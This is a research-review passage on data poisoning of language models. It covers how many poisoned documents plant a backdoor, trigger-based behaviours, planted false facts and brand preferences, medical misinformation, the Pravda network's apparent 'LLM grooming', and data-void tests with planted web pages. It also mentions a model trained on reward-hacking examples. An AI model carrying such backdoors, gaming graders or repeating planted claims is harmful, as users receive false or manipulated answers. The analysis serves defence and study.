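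Other studies also suggest that labels usually work on people. Ye and colleagues found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.43 standard deviations when nothing indicated whether a statement was true. When people saw some sign at first exposure that a statement was false, repeated statements scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than new ones. Phrases such as "it is unlikely that" and signs of an unreliable source both reversed the effect, although models ignored similar qualifiers in training. With plain labels, the estimated effect of repetition was 0.04, which suggests that labels cancel the effect but do not reverse it. That estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only five measurements.

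Koger (2026), in *Clarifying the Illusory Truth Effect*, showed 102 people trivia statements three times each and tested them a week later. Repetition raised truth ratings for unlabelled statements but lowered them for statements labelled false. Participants with a weaker memory of the source did not show a larger illusory truth effect, contrary to Skurnik and colleagues' explanation. *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* partly supports that explanation. Older adults remembered less precisely than younger adults which topics had included corrected fake news, but the two groups' overall accuracy was mostly similar.

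Psychologists call a related delayed change in opinion the sleeper effect. During the Second World War, Hovland and colleagues found that an army propaganda film had changed soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. They suggested that soldiers had at first discounted the film because of its source, and later remembered the message without connecting it to that source. Many attempts to reproduce the effect failed, and some researchers doubted that it existed. A 2004 meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín found the effect under narrower conditions, mainly when both the message and the reason to distrust it had a strong initial impact. The effect was also stronger when the reason for distrust came after the message.

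None of these human effects closely matches negation neglect. They depend on a warning that works at first and then fades from memory or loses its connection to the claim. Every training document repeated the warning, until the end of training, yet the models still came to treat the claim as true.

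## Backdoors planted by a fixed number of documents

The finetuning experiments used thousands of documents about a single claim and little competing text. Someone who plants text on the web can't control the mix this way, because developers combine web text with billions of other documents for pretraining. Adding more documents protects a model only if the effect of planted text depends on its share of the training data rather than on the number of planted documents. In that case, an attacker would need to plant more text as models and their training data grow.

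The best evidence comes from backdoors, which are behaviours planted during training that appear only when a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase, is present.

### The same 250 documents in small and large models

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for efficient training. The others, which had 600 million or 2 billion weights, were trained on half or twice that amount. Training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data, and trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents.

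The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it without first teaching the models to follow instructions. They measured the perplexity of the output, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step and is very high for random text. They counted a backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

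The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but it worked in none with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoors appeared after the models had trained on similar numbers of poisoned documents, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text by then.

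The amount of clean text also made little difference among models of the same size, where it varied fourfold. This suggests that the result across sizes wasn't only due to larger models generally learning more from each example, which could have made up for their extra clean text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor's success depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The attack needed somewhat more of them when many were in the same training step, perhaps because each step adjusts the weights only once.

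The figure of 250 documents applies to only one simple behaviour, for which the true minimum is between 100 and 250. Nobody knows whether a more complicated behaviour, such as an AI agent taking a harmful action in particular circumstances, would need many more.

### Finetuning, and what later training removes

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in finetuning. Souly and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, using between 1,000 and 100,000 examples of ordinary data. They then searched for a simple formula that fitted the results:

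success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and 34 when n is 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit equally well, so the small difference between these numbers matters more than their exact values.

Other settings can matter much more than the amount of clean data. When GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch languages, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers lowered the learning rate.

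Training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor in Pythia. In one test, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of further training steps, much as Chang and colleagues found for facts. Backdoors that started with almost perfect success rates faded at different speeds, depending on how the poisoned examples had been spread through training. In Llama, training on about 100,000 further clean examples nearly removed the backdoor.

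Training against the planted behaviour worked faster. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. A hundred of these reduced the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. But a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose such examples, unless safety training already targets the hidden behaviour.

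That may be why, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), a backdoor for producing gibberish survived the training that turns a model into a chatbot, while one for answering harmful requests did not. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but it has no examples that deal with gibberish after a strange phrase. Souly and colleagues also cite Hubinger and colleagues, who planted backdoors by finetuning rather than in pretraining and found that they did survive safety training, particularly in larger models.

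A backdoor that has stopped activating may still be in the model. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with no malicious content can strengthen a backdoor that had rarely activated before.

### Why other text dilutes a false fact more than a backdoor

These results seem to conflict with the experiments on false facts. When Churina and colleagues varied the share of false texts, the models' answers roughly followed that share. Krestnikov also found that models preferred whichever rule was more common in their training data.

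A likely explanation is that ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so it gives the model no examples of anything else following it, whereas every true statement about a subject makes a false answer about it less probable. This is an inference from the two sets of results, and no study has tested it directly.

Suppose a model reproduced the frequencies in its training text. If an invented phrase appeared 250 times, always before gibberish, the model would always write gibberish after it, however much other text it was trained on. If 250 documents gave a false answer to some question and 1,000 gave the true one, the model would give the false answer 20% of the time. If the number of true documents then grew to 20,000 while the number of false ones stayed the same, the rate would fall to 1.2%.

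This simple model wrongly predicts that 100 documents would have been enough for a backdoor, because it leaves out that a network needs a certain number of adjustments before it learns a new behaviour.

The important difference would then be how much text contradicts the planted material, rather than whether that material is a behaviour or a fact. If a training set of any size held only a handful of true statements about an obscure person, a few hundred false documents could outweigh them.

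Results on memorisation complicate this explanation. *Hubble* (2025) describes models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights, pretrained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens that included passages the researchers had inserted. When a password appeared only once, models trained on the smaller collection remembered it better, though nothing in the larger collection contradicted it. Forgetting could explain this, since the models also lost inserted text when training continued without it. Perhaps 250 documents with the same simple pattern reinforce it often enough to offset forgetting, while a password that appears once is not reinforced.

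Studies of general damage to a model also usually measure poisoning by the share of text that is poisoned. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the pretraining data and measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share. But they compared models trained on equal amounts of text, so a larger share always meant more corrupted tokens.

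A backdoor of this kind is not a belief either, since the model has only learned what to write after a certain phrase. Gibberish and a change of language make no claim that the model could treat as probable or improbable. Even if the planted response were a false statement, a model that asserted it only after the trigger would fail the test of using the claim across varied questions.

### When clean examples strengthen a backdoor

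Clean data can help a model learn a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) started with subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another copy of itself through unrelated text. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy, finetuned on 5,000 of these lists, still never answered in German.

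The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the second copy answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so longer training was not the cause. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced German at most 4% of the time.

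Clarke and colleagues explain this by pointing out that the poisoned lists always pair the task of continuing numbers with the name Michael, so either could be the cue for German. Training tends to link German to the task, which is the more prominent feature, so German doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the task without German, which leaves only the name to explain the difference.

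They turned this into a formula for how much of the trait the model learns:

L = 1 / [1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n)]

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and n is the number of clean ones. q runs from 0, when the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, when they are of the same kind. The constants a and c represent the pull of training towards the original model, and the researchers set them to 50 and 1,500 for illustration. The table gives some worked examples.

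| Poisoned examples (p) | Clean examples (n) | Similarity (q) | Trait learned (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 6% |

When there is a very large amount of similar clean data, the last term in the formula disappears and L depends only on the number of poisoned examples, which is what Souly and colleagues observed. Their finetuning data also contained the necessary contrast, since they matched every poisoned example with a harmful request that had no trigger and received a refusal. The formula may therefore explain part of their result, although Clarke and colleagues offer it only as a simplified hypothesis.

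The backdoor's strength also depended on how similar the clean data was to the poisoned data. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, the German answers disappeared. The researchers also trained a small network to classify handwritten digits, after marking some of the training digits with a white patch and labelling them 7. The network then classified 9.8% of other digits with the patch as 7. Adding correctly labelled copies of the same digits without the patch raised this to 60.5%, while adding an equal number of correctly labelled digits of other kinds lowered it to 6.2%.

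The effect also occurred with a more worrying trait. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of gaming a grading test, under a prompt that asked for this behavior. Before training, 4.3% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under the same prompt were misaligned. Training on these examples alone raised the figure to 6.7%, while training on a mixture of 20% these examples and 80% clean ones raised it to 15.7%. A developer who tested the suspicious examples by training on them alone would have seen only the smaller increase. Under a normal prompt, the figure stayed at about 4.5%.

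These experiments used two small language models and mostly trained small additions to their weights, so the effect may be weaker or absent in pretraining. Clean lists also weren't always necessary, since Gemma-3-4b learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone. When poisoned examples became so rare that many training steps contained none, adding more clean data reduced the effect.

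True statements should not strengthen an ordinary false belief in this way, because they contradict it and no trigger separates them from the false statements. But if all the false statements shared some feature that the true ones lacked, such as the style of a particular website, a model could learn to repeat the falsehood only in text with that feature. It would then have learned something about the website, and its confidence in the claim might hardly change.

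### False comparisons and brand preferences in pretraining

Zhang and colleagues planted false claims as well as backdoors. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Some of the poisoned text contained false comparisons, such as that Europe is larger than Africa or that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant. The rest favoured one company's product over another's. None of this text contained a trigger, so the claims could affect the answers given to any user.

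The researchers then trained the models as chatbots and asked new questions about the same comparisons. They counted how often a model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative. Poisoned models favored the planted answer more often than clean ones did, for both facts and products.

So pretraining can plant false answers that survive later training. But the 0.1% of 100 billion tokens that Zhang and colleagues poisoned is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues tested smaller shares only for the attack that makes a model output gibberish, which still worked at 0.001%. All their models were also trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned tokens from the effect of their share.

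A later study comes closer to separating them. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) took three pairs of companies and planted a preference for one company in each pair, such as Citroën over Renault, in models of five sizes. Larger models were trained on proportionally more text, so some pairs of models received about the same number of poisoned tokens even though the poisoned share of their training text differed tenfold. The next table compares four such pairs of models. It shows the increase, in percentage points, in how often each model favoured the planted answer.

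| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model and share | Effect | Larger model and share | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.3 million | 65M, 0.01% | 9.5 | 709M, 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 0.5–0.6 million | 150M, 0.01% | 16.0 | 1.3B, 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 2.6–2.8 million | 65M, 0.1% | 18.6 | 709M, 0.01% | 17.6 |
| 5–6 million | 150M, 0.1% | 20.1 | 1.3B, 0.01% | 18.7 |

In three of the four pairs, the effects were nearly equal despite the tenfold difference in share. The number of poisoned tokens therefore seems to have mattered more than their share, though larger models may also have learned more from each token.

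This doesn't refute the explanation based on competition, because the question of which car maker is better has no agreed answer. The clean models favoured the planted side in 52–55% of comparisons, close to chance, so ordinary text had apparently left them with little preference for the planted text to overcome. A proper test would plant a false answer to a question that the rest of the data clearly settles, then vary the number of true statements while keeping the number of false ones fixed.

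In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, later training removed most of the preference before a user would meet the models, especially the larger ones. Finetuning on clean conversations reduced the effect in the model with 1.3 billion weights from between 11 and 19 points to about 3. Both studies measured which of two answers was more probable, which is closer to credence than anything measured in the backdoor experiments. But neither tested whether a model would use the claim in its reasoning or defend it when challenged.

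Published text also has to pass a developer's filters before it can affect a model. Graf and colleagues simulated planted comments on web pages and found that, of the pages whose comments survived conversion to plain text, about 5.5% passed one set of filters. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed gibberish and similar backdoor material but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims, because a false sentence in ordinary English still has a meaning to preserve.

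### Medical misinformation at one token in 100,000

False medical claims are harder for an attacker to plant, because training data contains many accurate statements about the same subjects. Alber, Oermann and colleagues studied such claims in a January 2025 article in *Nature Medicine*. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where Oermann works, they inserted AI-generated misinformation into the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, and found a significantly greater risk of medical harm when the misinformation made up only 0.001% of the data.

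In one test, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 articles increased harmful content by 4.8%, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. TechSpot reports that at this share, 0.001%, more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information, and that the models also produced more harmful content about medical subjects the articles had not targeted. The 7% includes mistakes that a model trained without the articles would also make, so the 4.8% increase better measures the articles' effect.

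The increase is modest compared with the effect of Souly and colleagues' backdoors, which used fewer than half as many poisoned tokens and worked in every model. Competition from accurate medical text would explain the difference, but so could the difficulty of the task, since a model has to learn much more to pick up false medical claims than to produce gibberish after a trigger.

The researchers also estimated that an attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would need 40,000 articles. That is twenty times as many articles for twenty times as much text, so they assumed that success depends on the articles' share of the training text. If it depends on the number of articles instead, 2,000 would still be enough. We can't tell which is right from the study's results at a single size.

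Standard medical benchmarks did not reveal the poisoned models. The researchers therefore built a screening method that compares the medical statements in a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, this caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. Because the method uses only the answers, it works with any model and can also catch errors not caused by poisoning.

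The 91.9% is the method's sensitivity, which doesn't count false alarms. If 70 of 1,000 answers were harmful and the screen wrongly flagged 10% of the others, it would catch 64 harmful answers but also flag 93 harmless ones. The approach suits medicine because experts have already recorded many of its facts in databases. It would be much harder to apply to recent news, where no such record exists when a false story first appears.

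## The Pravda network and propaganda copied across the web

Researchers control how many copies of a claim a model is exposed to in a poisoning experiment, and propagandists can try to do the same on the open web. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin articles in many languages. Some of the people who traced it suspect that it targets language models rather than human readers.

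### Millions of articles and few readers

Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), who work for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or almost 10,000 a day. The network has about 150 sites. Around 40 of them are in Russian and have names that refer to regions of Ukraine, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network produces nothing original and takes its articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, so its copies add no evidence for the claims in them.

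The suspicion that the network targets language models comes mainly from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). Its researchers examined 108 new domains and subdomains, found largely identical automated pages, and concluded that the network "appears to be set up to flood large-language models", which they called LLM grooming. The sites have few human readers. SimilarWeb, a web analytics company, estimated that one English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month. Sadeghi and Blachez also quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told Russian officials in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI".

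This evidence doesn't prove what the network is for. Dougan's remark shows that at least one propagandist wants to influence language models, but a site with few readers may simply be a cheap automated site that failed to attract an audience.

### NewsGuard's audits

In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.5% of their answers, debunked it in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. NewsGuard's regular audits use false claims from the news in general, so they do not directly measure the network's influence.

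| Audit | Chatbots | Claims tested | Answers repeating a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 10 | From the news | 18% |
| March 2025 | 10 | 15 from the Pravda network | 33.5% |
| August 2025 | 10 | From the news | 35% |
| January 2026 | 11 | 10 from the news | Over 28% |

The rise between the two August audits is partly due to chatbots answering more questions. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that they declined to answer 31% of the questions in 2024 and none in 2025. Counting only the questions they answered, the false information rate rose from 26% to 35%. If all the remaining answers corrected the claim, corrections also rose, from 51% to 65% of all questions.

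NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which most chatbots had gained by then. One claim in the August 2025 audit was that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". It came from a forged news report with an AI-generated recording of Grosu's voice. Euronews (2025) reported that six chatbots repeated the claim as fact and that several of them linked to Pravda sites.

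The January 2026 figure comes from NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard tested the same eleven chatbots again in May, but its public summary gives no overall rate. In July it worked with NPR on a further test, described in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They wrote two questions about each of 15 false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran, one neutral (such as "did this happen?") and one that assumed the claim was true. Six chatbots with web access debunked the claims about three quarters of the time.

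NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search engines. By its criteria, a search failed if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false claim, and a chatbot failed if its answer did not challenge the claim at all. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often.

### A much lower rate from similar questions

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues challenged the March 2025 audit in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times each from Manchester and four times each from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

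Three of the prompts covered broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked. Five came from NewsGuard's report, and another five asked about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. All 34 citations of Pravda sites came in answers to the last two groups. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, which are topics with few reliable pages. When a search on such a topic finds nothing better, the chatbot uses the Pravda pages.

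They also accuse NewsGuard of using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, not publishing all its prompts or its scoring rules, and mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The published breakdown has a separate category for debunked claims, but outsiders can't check how NewsGuard applied it without the scoring rules.

The choice of topics can't explain the whole gap between 33.5% and 5%. Each prompt produced 32 answers, so NewsGuard's five prompts produced 160. Even if all 21 false answers had come from those five, the rate would have been only 13%. The two teams also tested different sets of chatbots and may have scored answers differently. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April, about six weeks after NewsGuard published its report. By then, searches on these topics could find articles debunking the claims, so the report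 may have filled some of the voids it identified.

The data-void explanation also fits the citations better than it fits the false answers. Only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link to support the false claim. Gemini gave about two thirds of the false answers, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. The researchers doubt that the chatbots were making things up, because several of them supported the same false claims. But a prompt that describes a false event in detail gives every chatbot the same claim, and some may just have repeated it.

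### How the choice of questions sets the rate

Other audits also show that chatbots repeat Russian propaganda more often on obscure subjects. Lawfare reports that when NewsGuard asked about the massacre of civilians in Bucha, which news organisations covered in many languages, every chatbot except DeepSeek identified it as a Russian atrocity. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested chatbots on topics where the researchers had first established that a data void existed. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. These figures are not directly comparable with NewsGuard's because GDI counted contested claims as well as false ones.

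Suppose chatbots repeat a false claim in 2% of answers about well-covered events and 40% of answers about obscure ones. An audit that asked only about obscure events would find a rate of 40%, and one that split its questions equally between the two would find 21%. Both figures would be correct, but if one in a hundred of users' questions about the war concerned an obscure event, users would get a false answer 2.4% of the time.

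A larger study, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), supports the lower estimates. Greene and Shapiro argue that earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they asked a few models a small number of questions. Using an automated system that can run many more, they found that leading chatbots repeated or cited Kremlin propaganda much less often than those audits suggested. This held even for questions about claims the Kremlin was promoting, and more strongly for general questions about Ukraine. When chatbots gave the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

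Results also depend on how answers are scored, because many are partly right. When NPR's researchers asked whether thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The answer added in its sixth paragraph that no official confirmation could be found. NPR did not count this as a debunk, but a more lenient scorer might have.

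### Three routes from copies to answers

Copies of a claim could affect a chatbot in three ways. They could enter its training data and change its weights. They could take up more of the search results, so that the model reads the claim several times before it answers. Or, if no other page covers the subject, one copy could be enough, and the number of copies would hardly matter. Alyukov and colleagues propose the third explanation.

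Researchers could tell these routes apart by changing one thing at a time and asking the same question again. The table shows what should happen to a false answer if only one route caused it.

| Change | Copies in training data | Many hits in search | No competing page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off web search | Remains | Disappears | Disappears |
| Cut the search results to one copy | Remains | Becomes less likely | Remains |
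| Add one reliable page to the results | May remain | Becomes slightly less likely | Becomes much less likely |

A citation is evidence that a chatbot searched the web, since a model that learned a claim in training can repeat it without finding a page. This weakens one argument by Alyukov and colleagues, that successful grooming would have led chatbots to cite Pravda sites on all kinds of topics. Grooming through training data might produce no citations at all, and true reports would probably outweigh its effect on any well-covered topic. The study's results therefore count against a broad effect on search results, but can't rule out that Pravda articles in training data affect what chatbots say about obscure subjects.

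### Copies in training data

The network's pages have started to reach text collections that developers use for training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, held 37 of the network's English-language pages in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release of the archive has about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one release, they would make up 0.002% of it.

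DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, says these pages will "almost certainly" skew future models. It cites the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, but claims about the war in Ukraine usually have to overcome contrary text, which the backdoor documents did not.

The group also tested whether Llama 3.1 405B had memorised propaganda by giving it the first sentence of an article and letting it continue. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles, so the researchers tested older material. Common Crawl had archived an article about biological laboratories by the Russian state broadcaster RT at least 17 times, and the model reproduced it almost word for word, though this doesn't show that the model believed it. The model reproduced nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, though the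 archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Meta may have filtered them out, or the individual articles may have had too few copies to be memorised.

The best evidence for the training route concerns China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched CulturaX, an open training collection, for long stretches of wording from articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. It found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language portion. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Filtering out known propaganda sites, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes for the Pravda network, would miss copies on other sites.

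Waight and colleagues then further pretrained Llama 2 13B on Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates and ordinary Chinese web pages both had smaller effects.

This experiment shows that training on state media can change a model's answers, but not that repetition caused the change. The scripted articles may have been more flattering as well as more repetitive, and the experiment did not compare many copies of one article with a few. It also measured how favourable the answers were, not whether the model accepted a false factual claim. The Chinese government censors criticism as well as distributing its own text, so the training data would have contained less that contradicted that text.

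Competing text can also disappear without censorship. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) traced state-owned and state-funded media in FineWeb, another training collection. Among the English pages from these media, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The jump in the last year came mostly from independent broadcasters blocking the programs that collect web pages. State media as a whole made up only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of those in Uyghur and 7.8% of those in Belarusian, so a false claim in those languages would have far less text competing with it.

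### Tests with planted pages

Several people have tested the third route directly by publishing a harmless falsehood and waiting for chatbots to repeat it. Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, wrote a page on a personal website that ranked technology reporters by skill at eating hot dogs, with Germain in first place. Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours, as Germain explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Almost nobody had searched for the subject before, so no other pages competed with it.

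A team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented a skin condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by looking at screens and rubbing one's eyes. In 2024 the team uploaded only two fake studies of it to a preprint server, and chatbots later described the condition as real, Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. The studies were online long enough that they could have reached a model through its training data as well as through search, so this test can't separate the two routes.

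Guerra, Jobe and colleagues ran a much more systematic test in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026). They invented 56 harmless claims, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, and published one page about each. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, nearly always as a cited source.

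Search visibility mattered most. The page appeared in 56% of answers when it was on a long-established site, in 29% when it was on a new site that the researchers had submitted to Google, and in none when it was on a new site they had not submitted. This is strong evidence that the claims reached the answers through search.

Of the 149 answers that used or cited a planted page, 40 included a warning or expressed doubt. The other 109, or 22% of all answers, repeated the invented claim without either. A sceptical question made a warning more likely but did not reliably keep the page out of the answer. Claims tied to recent events got through most often and conspiracy theories least often, perhaps because conspiracy theories trigger the models' safeguards.

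### The route that the evidence favours

Current evidence suggests that chatbots more likely pick up specific false claims through web search, on topics that no competing page covers. One planted page can be enough, chatbots do well on events that reliable outlets have covered, and the known citations of Pravda sites are mostly about obscure details. A commentary by NewsGuard's co-chief executive, *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, also blames these gaps in coverage, so the two sides disagree more about how common the problem is than about its cause. The Chinese results suggest that a general slant in favour of a government is more likely to come from training data, at least in languages where that government controls much of the available text.

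No one has tested on the live web whether extra copies of a claim in search results increase its influence on a model. In the laboratory, models favored a copied table over a more credible source, but Guerra and colleagues planted only one page for each claim and left campaigns with several pages to future work. NPR found that state-aligned sites appeared more often among Claude's sources when it failed to debunk a claim than when it succeeded. That fits the second route, but such sites would also appear more often when there was little else to cite.

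The Pravda network's size could matter even if repetition does not, because a larger network can cover more obscure claims. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that it targets data voids, because it translates pro-Kremlin articles in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that publishes almost 10,000 articles a day will sometimes publish the only page on a subject, or the only one in a particular language, by accident.

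## Defences suggested by research on people

Developers can't stop a network like Pravda from publishing, but they can change how a model handles the copies it receives. Psychologists have tried asking people to judge a claim when they first see it, warning them about falsehoods, naming the claim's source and correcting the claim afterwards. Each of these remedies has a rough counterpart for language models. Developers can also remove copies before a model processes them, an option that human readers lack.

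### Judging a claim at first sight

People who judge whether a statement is true when they first read it show little illusory truth effect later. Ye and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.10 standard deviations after such a judgement, compared with 0.42 after an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statement is, and 0.47 after only reading it.

Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, tested whether judging a statement's truth helps by bringing knowledge to mind. Students first rated true and false statements for either interest or truth. One false statement was that the leopard is the fastest land animal. The students then rated the truth of these statements and some new ones on a six-point scale, and a final quiz showed which facts each student knew. The table gives the average truth rating of repeated falsehoods minus that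 of new ones, from one experiment with an immediate test (68 students) and one with a two-day delay (89 students).

| Fact contradicted, time of test | Interest rated first | Truth rated first |
|---|---|---|
| Known, immediate | +0.29 | −0.12 |
| Unknown, immediate | +0.14 | +0.15 |
| Known, two days later | +0.20 | −0.09 |
| Unknown, two days later | +0.14 | +0.17 |

Judging truth first removed the effect of repetition for facts the students knew, but not for facts they didn't know. In an earlier experiment by the same team, people took longer to judge truth than interest (5.6 seconds against 4.1), but if the extra time explained the benefit, it should have helped with unknown facts too.

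Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, got a different result using claims about products from made-up brands, which nobody could check from memory. The 527 people who only read the claims later rated them truer than new ones. Another 519 people first judged whether each claim was true, and later rated old and new claims about equally true.

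The delay before the test can't explain this disagreement. Bell and colleagues tested people after about a minute of arithmetic, and Brashier and colleagues found no benefit for unknown facts even in an immediate test. Bell and colleagues suggest that people tag each claim they judge as "true" or "false" and sometimes remember the tag. Memory for these tags is fragile, which would fit an earlier experiment they cite, where the effect returned after a week. It is still unclear why the tags didn't help Brashier and colleagues' students with facts they didn't know.

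The remedy also works outside trivia. Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, found in a study of 575 people that repetition made news headlines seem more accurate if people had first rated how interesting the headlines were, but not if they had first rated how true they were. According to *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (2024), even content moderators are susceptible to repetition, but an early focus on accuracy protects them.

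In the closest experiment on a model, GPT-3 rated the truth of each statement twice, and its ratings did not rise on average. The first rating was still in the prompt, so GPT-3 may simply have matched the second rating to the first. A better test would have the model judge each statement, then delete the verdict and keep the statement in the context. If the effect of repetition came back, the written verdict had been preventing it. That would still be useful, because a developer can leave verdicts in the context. For instance, a retrieval system could ask the model to judge each passage before writing an answer.

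Ordinary training has no such step, because nothing makes the model compare a sentence with what it has already learned. A developer can add one by having a model judge each document before training and leaving out those it rejects. The limit that Brashier and colleagues found in people should apply here too. A judging model that has learned the capital of France can reject documents that say it is Marseille, but it has no information for checking a claim about a new product. If the judging model was trained on earlier copies of a falsehood, it might even approve new ones. The medical screening described earlier avoids this problem by checking answers against an outside database.

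### Warnings before and after exposure

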